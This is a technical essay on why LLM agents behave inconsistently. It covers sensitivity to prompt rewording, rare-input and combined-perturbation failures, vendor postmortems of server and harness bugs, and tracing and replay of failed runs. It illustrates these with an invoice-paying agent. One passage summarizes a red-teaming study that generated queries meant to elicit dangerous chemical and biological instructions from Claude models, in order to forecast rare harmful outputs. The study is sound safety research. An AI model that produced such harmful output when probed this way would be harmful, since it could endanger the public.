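Two people can ask an agent for the same thing in different words and get different results. Suppose the usual request to the invoice agent is "Pay invoice 2291 from Andersen Freight. Its amounts are in thousands of euros." Someone could change the wording in several ways.

| Change | New wording | What a reliable agent would do |
|---|---|---|
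| Synonym | "Settle" replaces "Pay" | Make the same payment |
| Order | The sentence about thousands comes first | Make the same payment |
| Typing errors | "pls pay inv 2291 from Andersen Frieght" | Make the same payment |
| Emphasis | "This is urgent" | Make the same payment, with the same checks |
| Suggested answer | "I think it comes to 48.2 euros" | Check the figure and correct it |
| Missing detail | The sentence about thousands is gone | Find the unit on the invoice, or ask |

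Using synonyms, reordering a request or making typing errors does not change the task. Adding emphasis, suggesting an answer or leaving out a detail gives the agent different information, so a change in its behaviour may be reasonable. For example, when Park and colleagues' planning agent stopped a simulation early, it cited the user's request for a "quick" one. An engineer needs to know which kind of change preceded a failure, because a missing detail may be the fault of whoever wrote the request.

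### Why a model responds to both kinds of change

Every token in the context, including commas, capital letters and misspellings, enters the calculation that scores the next token. The model has no separate stage that works out what a request means and then discards the wording. Training reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that a large effect from phrasing would be surprising, because developers train models on many phrasings of the same tasks.

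As with rounding, the effect of a change in wording depends on how close the decision was. Suppose replacing "Pay" with "Settle" lowers the right supplier's lead over the wrong one by one point. If the lead was four points, the right supplier's probability falls only from 98% to 95%. If it was half a point, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, and an agent with greedy decoding goes from always choosing the right supplier to always choosing the wrong one.

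A model that ignored small changes in wording would be worse, because a single word can change the meaning, as with "EUR" and "EUR thousands". In an extreme example from *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a robot control model completed a task in 77% of attempts when told to pick a tool and break some ice blocks, 70% when the researchers rephrased the instruction, and 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". The scene was enough to determine the task, so the model could succeed without using the instruction. Stable results under rewording can therefore mean that a system isn't following its instructions.

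### The dispute over early measurements

The early evidence came from tests in which models answered single questions without tools. A 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues measured how sensitive models were to "spurious features" of a prompt, such as its formatting, and other researchers soon reported similar effects. Hua and colleagues describe a case in which labelling the options in a multiple-choice science test with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

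Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Some tests compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without checking the answer it writes. Others require an exact string match, so "fifty years" is marked wrong if the answer key has "50 years". Rewording a request can change the form of a right answer and cause the scoring program to mark it wrong.

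To test this, they gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates, using greedy decoding, and scored the answers both ways. On the science test, Google's small Gemma 2 model scored between 25% and 90% under the usual method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

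But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a new wording corrects five answers in a hundred and makes five others wrong, the accuracy is unchanged. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to a sample of 300 questions, each asked using all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates produced right answers and others produced wrong ones. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. The answers were generated without random sampling, so sampling can't explain these differences, although rounding may have caused a few.

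So the objection holds against claims about average scores on older tests, and it's a good reason to distrust rankings based on one template. It is less reassuring to a firm that needs a particular invoice paid correctly. The models tested were also small or are now old, and none was acting as an agent.

### What happens when researchers reword tasks for agents

Many agent tests avoid the scoring problem by checking what the agent did. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and treats two descriptions of a task as equivalent if they should leave the database in the same final state. If the request is to book the cheapest flight for Bob, the scoring program checks for a confirmed reservation on that flight in Bob's name, however the agent words its reply.

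The lighter level of rewording used synonyms, different date formats and a different order of requirements. The stronger level added paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections partway through. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% at the stronger level. Each figure comes from 160 runs, half of them with simulated tool failures, so the number of failed runs rose from 5 to 19. Most of the drop appeared at the lighter level, so the irrelevant information and corrections can't explain all of it. GPT-4o succeeded in 88.8% of runs at the stronger level. Both models are several generations old, and 20 tasks are too few to predict results on other tasks.

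Rabanser and colleagues included newer models in their tests. They used GPT-4o to write five versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. They then divided each model's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. For most models, the ratio stayed close to 1 when the researchers made tools fail or renamed the fields in the tools' output. Rewording the request lowered accuracy more. The size of the drop varied substantially between models, and the latest ones showed modest improvement.

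The cap biases the ratio downwards. A model that does equally well on both versions will score slightly above or below 1 by luck, and the cap lowers only the scores above 1. But the same cap applied to the tool failures and renamed fields, so it probably doesn't explain why rewording came out worse. Rigid scoring can't explain the result on τ-bench either, because τ-bench checks the final state of the database. It could explain part of the result on GAIA, which compares the agent's answer with a short reference answer.

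Some kinds of rewording lower an agent's performance far more than others. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested four small models trained to act in a simulated science laboratory. The average score was 51 with the original instructions, 50 to 52 when the actions were reworded, and 30 when an object's name was replaced with a synonym. This is plausibly because the agent has to match the noun in its instructions with the laboratory's name for the object, but can carry out an action whatever the instructions call it. If so, replacing "pay" with "settle" in the invoice agent's instructions would be much safer than replacing "Andersen Freight" with "the Danish hauliers".

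Changing the format of a request can reduce accuracy even more. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) switched the structured data in a tool-calling test from JSON to XML. The accuracy of an agent running on Kimi-K2 fell to 0.1% because the model wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets. The same calls succeeded in JSON, but an engineer who saw only the XML version would find a consistent error.

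Other tests find that wording has almost no effect. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent running on Qwen3-235B succeeded in 30% of episodes when the researchers rotated three phrasings of each request and 33% when they didn't. With a gate, a check in the harness that blocks steps out of turn, the figures were 98% and 97%. The paper also describes how a gate can wrongly report that a step is already done, which causes the agent to skip it. An engineer who had just changed the phrasing might blame the model for this harness fault.

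### Did the new wording keep the meaning?

Models usually write the rewordings, and some of them change the task. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Another example comes from a level of heavier rewording that they didn't use for their main results. The original customer "would like" to leave after 11, but the reworded one wants nothing earlier, so an agent that treats the two requests differently is reading them correctly.

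*AgentRobustBench* (2026) checks whether its rewordings kept their meaning by having GPT-5.4 rate about 50 of each type on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ran from 4.7, for rewordings of parameters, to 5.0, and no rewording scored 2 or lower. This makes gross changes of meaning unlikely. But a score of 3 means that a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous, which is enough to make an agent send money to the wrong person. The reported share of bad rewordings excludes those that scored 3.

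The losses are larger when researchers change the information on purpose. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, after removing, adding or falsifying information in the request, the procedures, the earlier history or the tool descriptions. The models lost an average of 22% of their score on professional tasks such as investment banking and 26% on tasks in ordinary software. On the professional tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 81 to 68 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 86 to 81.

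On the software tasks, removing a detail from the user's request did much more harm than any other change. The agent could get the detail by asking for it, so an agent that noticed the gap could still succeed. Yagubyan found that tool arguments vary most on unclear tasks, which fits this result, since an agent that guesses a missing detail may guess differently each time.

Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered one. In 27 of them the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and continue with it. Some of the 30 failures may have happened by chance, though, because each version of a task ran only once. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every version would succeed on the original and fail on the altered one 16% of the time.

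### Separating wording from chance

Let *q* be the probability of success with a particular wording, and let *Y* be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The total variance of the results splits much as in Milletarì and Kundu's formula, with wordings in place of tasks:

Var(*Y*) = E[*q*(1 − *q*)] + Var(*q*)

The first term is the average variance within a wording, which comes from chance, and the second is the variance between wordings.

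Suppose the invoice agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with one wording and 5 of 10 with another. If the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, the variance within a wording would average (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17 and the variance between wordings would be 0.04, for a total of 0.21. Chance would account for about four-fifths of the variation, even though one wording was much better.

Ten runs of each wording don't establish that one wording is better. If wording made no difference, a split at least this unlikely would still arise about one time in seven (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). With the same success rates over 20 runs each, p would be about 0.014.

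The more wordings an engineer tests, the easier it is to mistake chance for a real difference between them. If ten wordings all succeed 70% of the time and each is run ten times, the best and worst will differ by about four successes on average. An engineer who deploys the best-scoring wording may have gained nothing. The remedy is to rerun the best and worst wordings and count only the new results.

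Some published figures also do not separate the effect of wording from chance. Raj and colleagues ran each wording three times and report that pass or fail results agreed between runs 75% to 90% of the time when they reworded the instructions. They test this against perfect agreement, which an agent can miss through chance alone. If an agent had a 0.9 probability of success on every task in every wording, two runs would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Agreement between wordings shows an effect of wording only if it is lower than agreement between runs with the same wording. Their separate test for sequences of actions makes that comparison.

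### Why debugging can hide the error

Programmers often debug a function by adding a line that prints an intermediate result. The equivalent for an agent seems to be an extra instruction, such as "State which supplier you chose and why before you pay." But the instruction changes the context for the payment, and so does the explanation the model writes in response. The agent may now compare the two supplier names properly for the first time, and the failure disappears for as long as the instruction is there. Other instructions can do harm, as when a length limit reduced the quality of an agent's code. Code in the harness can record the context and the output without changing either.

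The agent framework may already be adding text to the model's input. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several frameworks that can do this when a tool fails. A plugin for Google's agent kit retries the tool up to three times with guidance to reflect on the error, and Claude Code lets users attach code that adds context after a failed call. An engineer who turns on such a feature while investigating a failure is no longer testing the same agent. The paper's October 2026 survey found no common model server or gateway that rewrites failed tool results, so the framework is the place to look for extra text.

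Simplifying the input to find the cause of a failure is similarly difficult. With an ordinary program, an engineer can delete half of the input, check whether the program still crashes, and repeat until only the cause is left. But if an agent fails 30% of the time and the engineer deletes a paragraph from its instructions, five successful runs in a row are weak evidence that the paragraph caused the failures, because the unchanged agent would also succeed five times in a row 17% of the time.

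Even if deleting a paragraph really does reduce failures, the paragraph may not have contained a mistake. When two suppliers are nearly tied, deleting almost any sentence could change which one wins. The engineer can test for this by restoring the paragraph, deleting an irrelevant one of similar length, and running that version just as many times. If the failures disappear again, the decision is fragile, and the engineer should look at the supplier names before rewriting the instructions.

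## Why do some failures appear only under rare conditions?

Some agents fail only on inputs that rarely arrive, or only while a server or a long session is in an unusual state. Such an agent can pass a thousand tests and still pay the wrong company about once a month. An engineer has to find an input that makes the agent fail before they can look for the cause by changing the input's wording or deleting paragraphs from it.

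### How many tests does a rare failure need?

Suppose one invoice in 2,000 comes from a supplier whose name closely resembles another supplier's and has the note about thousands on its last page. The invoice agent pays 30% of those invoices incorrectly and all the others correctly. A randomly chosen invoice has a 0.00015 chance (1/2,000 × 0.3) of causing a wrong payment.

If the firm tests 1,000 random invoices, the probability that it sees no failures is (1 − 0.00015)^1000, or about 0.86. It would need about 20,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An agent that handles 100,000 invoices a year would make about 15 wrong payments.

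Running the same invoices again is less likely to reveal the failure than testing new ones. If the firm ran 100 invoices ten times each, it would still do 1,000 runs, but its chance of seeing the failure would fall from 14% to 5%, because 100 invoices are less likely to include one of the dangerous kind.

The failure is much easier to reproduce once the firm has saved the context of a payment that went wrong. Each run from that context fails 30% of the time, so nine runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.7⁹).

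If a test shows no failures at all, the firm can still estimate how high the failure rate might be. It needs the rate *p* at which *n* clean tests in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This upper limit is 20 times the true rate in this example and would allow 300 wrong payments a year.

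The rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of invoices as the real work. If the firm runs 100 invoices ten times each, the limit on the share of invoices that the agent always gets wrong is 3%, because *n* is 100, not 1,000.

### Uncommon inputs

Random testing is inefficient, so it makes sense to write tests for unusual cases deliberately. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models 865 programming tasks from four benchmarks, and all six failed on 114 of them. The researchers inspected the programs for those tasks and found mishandled edge cases (uncommon or boundary inputs) in 29.

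In one task, the program had to convert the files in a folder to CSV. Every model wrote a program that converted the files at the top level and ignored those in subfolders. Such a program works on most folders but fails on every folder with files in subfolders. To a user, the fault would seem intermittent, even though the program does the same thing every time.

Each model tried each task only once, so the study can't show whether a second attempt would have included the subfolders. Six models made the same mistake, which suggests a shared weakness rather than chance. But some tasks were ambiguous. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special network addresses, as Python programmers usually do, and failed because the test expected them.

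A request can also be hard because it resembles a more common one. In 45 of the 114 tasks, models solved the wrong type of problem. One task was to determine whether a string of square brackets contained a certain kind of nesting, and all six models treated it as the textbook exercise of checking whether brackets balance. An invoice agent might similarly pay a credit note, which reduces what the firm owes, as if it were an ordinary invoice.

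Boundaries in an agent's instructions need tests on both sides. If payments above 50,000 euros require a manager's approval, a test with 60,000 euros doesn't show whether the agent needlessly asks for approval at 49,000. *AdaT²* (2026) compares two programs that generate tests for airline, banking, retail and telecom agents. In every domain, each program's tests covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the explicit boundaries they addressed.

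Other triggers are inputs that nobody would think to write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how models reply to short strings that mix characters from several writing systems and contain no clear request. The models often wrote that the text was unreadable and that they should stop or ask for clarification, but continued anyway. Some invented a task, and others repeated one phrase until they reached the output limit. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. An agent could receive a similar string if text-recognition software garbled a scanned page.

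### Harmless changes that cause failures together

Testing unusual features one at a time misses failures that occur only when two are combined. Wan and Wang (2026) measured this in *M³-Test* with four small models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They tested all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions.

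The two models from the Qwen family each answered some questions correctly both in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes. The models failed between 26% and 29% of these questions with at least one combination of changes, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. For example, one model correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question had a few wrong characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were present.

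Testing only the most extreme combinations wouldn't have exposed this error. The same question passed all 25 tests that combined changes at full strength, but failed four that used weaker changes. Of the Qwen questions that passed every full-strength test, 11% to 14% failed at some other strength.

With 400 chances to fail, some questions would fail through chance or bad grading alone. To check for chance, Wan and Wang reran every failed combination for the Qwen models. About 90% failed again, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of comparable passes failed when rerun. Most failures were therefore consistent errors with very narrow triggers. The percentages may be quite different for larger models that read text.

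It is hard to test any agent on every combination of input features. Suppose ten uncommon features each appear independently in 1% of invoices. A given pair appears in only one invoice in 10,000, but there are 45 possible pairs, so about one invoice in 230 has at least two of the features.

Software testers often deal with this by choosing a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. With 25 tests per question, this method found 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions that had a hidden failure. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80%. A firm that changes models therefore has reason to keep the cases its old model failed.

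*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a reason why certain pairs of concepts cause failures. A model represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If two directions are at right angles, the strength of one concept doesn't affect a measurement of the other. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, a simple measurement of one concept also picks up 60% of the other's strength.

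Lu and colleagues argue that real models separate overlapping concepts imperfectly, so two concepts represented by close directions interfere when they appear together. In theory, a model could separate overlapping concepts perfectly as long as only a few were active at once. Lu and colleagues tested their claim on small models trained to follow artificial commands, and on LLMs that answered multi-step questions or recalled facts in different languages. Models combined concepts reliably when the directions were nearly at right angles, and made more errors when they were close.

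The method can predict which combinations are risky before anyone tests them, but it requires access to the model's internal values. The results are correlational, so they don't prove that the overlap causes the errors.

### Forecasting failures that tests haven't shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of inputs to estimate the risk from a much larger one. A single run only passes or fails, but every input has some probability *p* of causing a failure, and an input that passed with a *p* of 1% is more worrying than one with a *p* of one in a billion. The method measures how quickly the highest *p* rises as the number of inputs grows:

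1. Estimate *p* for each test input.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate *S*, the share of all inputs that would score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to find the score that one input in *n* exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains why the line is straight. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, which is a straight line on these axes. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs then multiplies the logarithm of the highest *p* by the same factor.

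For example, suppose the worst of 100 invoices has a *p* of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the forecast shrinks it by a quarter of its current value for each further tenfold increase in invoices.

| Number of invoices | Highest *p* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (10⁻³) | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (10^−2.25) | forecast |
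| 100,000 | 2.1% (10^−1.69) | forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries designed to make Claude models from 2024 explain how to produce 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each query would produce a specific harmful sentence, and used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

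The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

The method requires a lot of computation for agents. A model can calculate the probability of a given sentence in a single pass, but an agent can reach a wrong payment by many routes, so the firm would have to estimate *p* by running each invoice many times. Running each of 1,000 invoices 100 times takes 100,000 runs, five times as many as random testing needs to find the failure in the first example. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by stopping early on inputs that look safe.

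Better sampling could further reduce the computation needed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many outputs at once and regularly shifts computation to the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. The method uses the model's internal values to choose those outputs, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. It also estimates the risk of failure only for given inputs and doesn't search for new ones.

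Jones and colleagues' forecast can fail badly when the test set lacks a dangerous kind of input. If one invoice in 2,000 is of that kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. The line would then describe only the ordinary invoices, and it might predict a highest *p* of 0.56% among 10,000 invoices when a few have a *p* of 30%.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large forecasting errors in practice. They used real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks more closely follow the line the forecast assumes. In two artificial test settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. However, a firm that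 rents its model usually can't train it this way.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts from a random 30% of 7,725 queries. But these queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, so the 30% would have included some paraphrases of almost every request. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when a whole kind of request is missing.

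### Server faults that look like chance

A failure that occurs in 30% of runs will probably appear at least once in nine runs from a saved context, but only if the context contains the trigger. The trigger may instead be in the state of the servers, which a customer can't save or see.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September of that year.

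| Fault | Effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from servers configured for very long contexts | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A server setting was wrong | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Three models, for between four and nine days |
| A compiler bug affected token selection | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

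The routing fault began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too, so one user could get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague with the same request got good ones.

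The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Because of this mismatch in precision, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed.

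In a simplified example, supplier 117 has a probability of 0.978, which rounds to 0.977 in the 16-bit format BF16. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, which is 0.978. Another keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it uses the 16-bit figure for 117, so it discards 117. The software may then choose 104 instead. Unlike the normal rounding differences between batches, this kind of fault could overturn a choice that was almost certain.

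In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

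A customer could hardly have distinguished this bug from ordinary sampling variation. Even if the model had assigned the wrong token almost no probability, a customer who saw three of 100 identical requests go wrong would naturally have concluded that *p(c)* was about 3%. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but undid the change for that model as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens.

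Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Tests of overall quality can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose tasks succeed 80% of the time on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls only to 79.84%. An engineer would need about a million runs from before the misrouting began and another million from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the right and wrong servers directly would take only about 80 runs on each.

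These figures and explanations come from Anthropic alone. Outsiders can't check them, or the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

### An agent that forgot after an hour's pause

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026, in which the faults were in the harness, not on the model's servers. Users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and the company traced the complaints to three changes. The first was a deliberate reduction in the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on 7 April.

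The second change had a rare trigger. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the reasons for past edits and tool calls are available at each new step. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour of inactivity. By then, the server would have discarded its cached calculations, so a shorter context would take less computation to process.

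The harness should have deleted the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind that action disappeared. Users noticed that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and made strange tool choices.

The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it works out that the amounts are in thousands, then waits two hours for a manager to approve the payment. When it resumes, the invoice is still in its context but its conclusion about the unit is gone. It has to interpret the invoice again and may get the unit wrong this time.

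An automated test that runs a task from start to finish in a few minutes would never trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. One involved message queues on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and everyday use by employees, and it took more than a week to find the cause.

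The third change, added on 16 April, was an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the instructions, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The company removed the limit on 20 April.

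This instruction was present in every session, so the condition was rare only in that the original tests didn't include a task that exposed the harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs the 3% figure is based on. When a company runs many evaluations, one score may drop by chance, although a drop for both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. This report, too, is the company's own account, and it names no outside investigator who confirmed the causes.

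### How common are these faults in agent projects?

Few companies publish such reports, but many open-source projects make their bug reports public. Chen and colleagues used these to find their 255 agent-reactive bugs, which depend on a particular response from the model. They collected all 32,373 reports and requests filed up to April 2026 for the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI.

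Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions, and bugs that occur before any call to the model, which left 11,288 reports. The researchers kept the 3,037 that had a linked code change or enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers spent about 150 hours each reading these reports, and together they classified 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive. They both classified a small initial sample independently and then divided the rest, so most classifications began as one person's judgement.

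These faults make up 8.4% of actively discussed bug reports, so they are a noticeable part of the work of maintaining an agent, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in use. Besides the 108 silent errors, there were 71 crashes, 34 cases in which the user saw a raw error message, 33 loops of repeated actions, and 9 cases in which the agent stopped responding.

Silent errors made up 56 of the 82 bugs in Codex but only 5 of the 47 in LangChain, where 37 were crashes. LangChain often raises an exception when the model's output doesn't match the expected format, so the developer at least knows something went wrong.

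Several of the bugs needed an unusual state or an unusual piece of text:

- Codex automatically shortened the history of a long job and left out the edits it had already made. The agent behaved as if it had just started and wrote a new plan.
- Gemini CLI passed a description of a code change to the command line. The description contained backticks, a punctuation mark that tells the command line to run the text between them, so that text disappeared from the description.
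- A command in Codex timed out but left another process running, and the harness waited for it indefinitely.
- A CrewAI user asked for one database record, and the agent fetched ten thousand. The next request was too long for the model.

In the backtick case, the model's text was valid, but the harness would have mishandled it every time. The failure seems random to a user because the model only sometimes puts backticks in its descriptions.

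Developers' own tests miss much of the harness code that depends on the model's output. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied this code in ten popular open-source agents. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, the alternative paths the code can take at a decision. Line coverage ranged from 5% to 93% across projects. When the researchers inserted artificial faults, the tests caught about a third of them.

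Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, of which 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 when the researchers submitted the paper. It also caught 43 of 250 older bugs, while the best competing tool caught 2. Even tests that run every line of code can miss bugs, because a test can run the line that passes a description to the command line without ever using a description that contains a backtick.

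## What does the record of a failed run preserve, and can the run be replayed?

When a rare failure takes months to appear, a firm would rather study it than wait for another. If the trace is complete, an engineer can rerun, hundreds of times, the step where the invoice agent chose Anderson Freight, but an incomplete trace may show only that the money went to the wrong account.

### What a trace needs to contain

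OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets widely used standards for monitoring software. The last column of this table is based on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which lists what software should record about each model and tool call.

| What to save | Why it matters | Does the standard record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context of each inference step | The harness may have shortened the history or retrieved only part of a document | Only if switched on |
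| The model's exact output | It shows whether the mistake came from the model or from later software | Only if switched on |
| Tool arguments and results | The harness can alter a call, and outside data can change | Only if switched on |
| The model's name, as requested and as returned | The provider may have used a different version | Yes, if available |
| Temperature and seed | They affect how the software draws each token | Yes, if set |
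| The time of each call | An engineer can compare it with known server faults | Yes |
| The harness version | A bug may exist in only one version | Not among the fields for these calls |
| The state of files and databases | Later steps depend on it | No |

The standard leaves out prompts, outputs and tool results by default because they are often large and sensitive. By default, the trace of Monday's payment would include the names of the model and the payment tool and the token counts, but not the supplier number. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting references to it in the trace. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes them as still in development.

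The record of a failed run needs to include the exact context the model received at each step, as well as the conversation the user saw. When the Claude Code bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, the user's messages looked normal, and only that context would have shown the gap. The invoice firm likewise needs both the PDF and the text its software extracted, in the order the model received it.

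Saving the exact context at every step takes a lot of space because the agent resends its history each time. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the contexts contain about 5 million tokens in total, although only 100,000 are new. A harness can avoid most of this repetition by saving each new piece of text once, along with a list of the pieces that made up each context.

### Three meanings of "replay"

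In playback, the harness runs again with the model's recorded outputs. In re-execution, the agent starts the whole task again with the same inputs. In resampling, the engineer restores a recorded state and has the model generate new outputs from there, usually many times.

| Method | What it needs | What it can answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Recorded outputs and the harness code | Does the harness handle this output correctly? | How likely the model was to produce it |
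| Re-execution | The original inputs and a working agent | How often does the agent succeed at this task now? | How likely the recorded mistake was at its step |
| Resampling | The exact context and the same model, plus the files and databases if the run is to continue | How often does this mistake happen from this point? | Why the model makes it |

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a playback system that saves the input and output of every marked model call, tool call and routing decision. On playback, the third model call gets the third recorded output. If changed code makes more or fewer calls than the original run, the lookup fails and the test stops with an error.

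The system can also run some of the code live. In one of its six test cases, an agent that was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock misread the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replayed the model's recorded mistake but ran a new version of the trading tool that capped the value of an order, and the cap blocked the sale. Replaying the tool's recorded result as well would not have tested this fix, because the new code would never have run.

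Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools in the six cases. Tests with live tools caught 51 of the alterations, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that played back everything caught none. But the cases were three-step agents that they had built themselves, with simulated model calls, so the results show that the mechanism works but give little evidence about long, messy runs.

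The invoice firm could use playback to feed `pay("S-104", 48200)` into a payment tool that compares the supplier's bank account with the one on the invoice. This would test the new check without waiting for the model to make the mistake again. However, the firm can't use playback to estimate *p(c)*, because every playback would contain the same mistake whether *p(c)* was 0.02 or 0.98. Playback also can't test a new instruction to the model, because the recorded output was a response to the old one.

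### How often does a failure come back?

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared re-execution with resampling on 536 failed runs. The runs came from three multi-agent frameworks working on web tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Restarting the task reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts, but only 41% of the failures recurred in all three attempts.

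Successes were even less stable. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. At least 536 of the 600 original runs had failed, so many of the successes were probably lucky.

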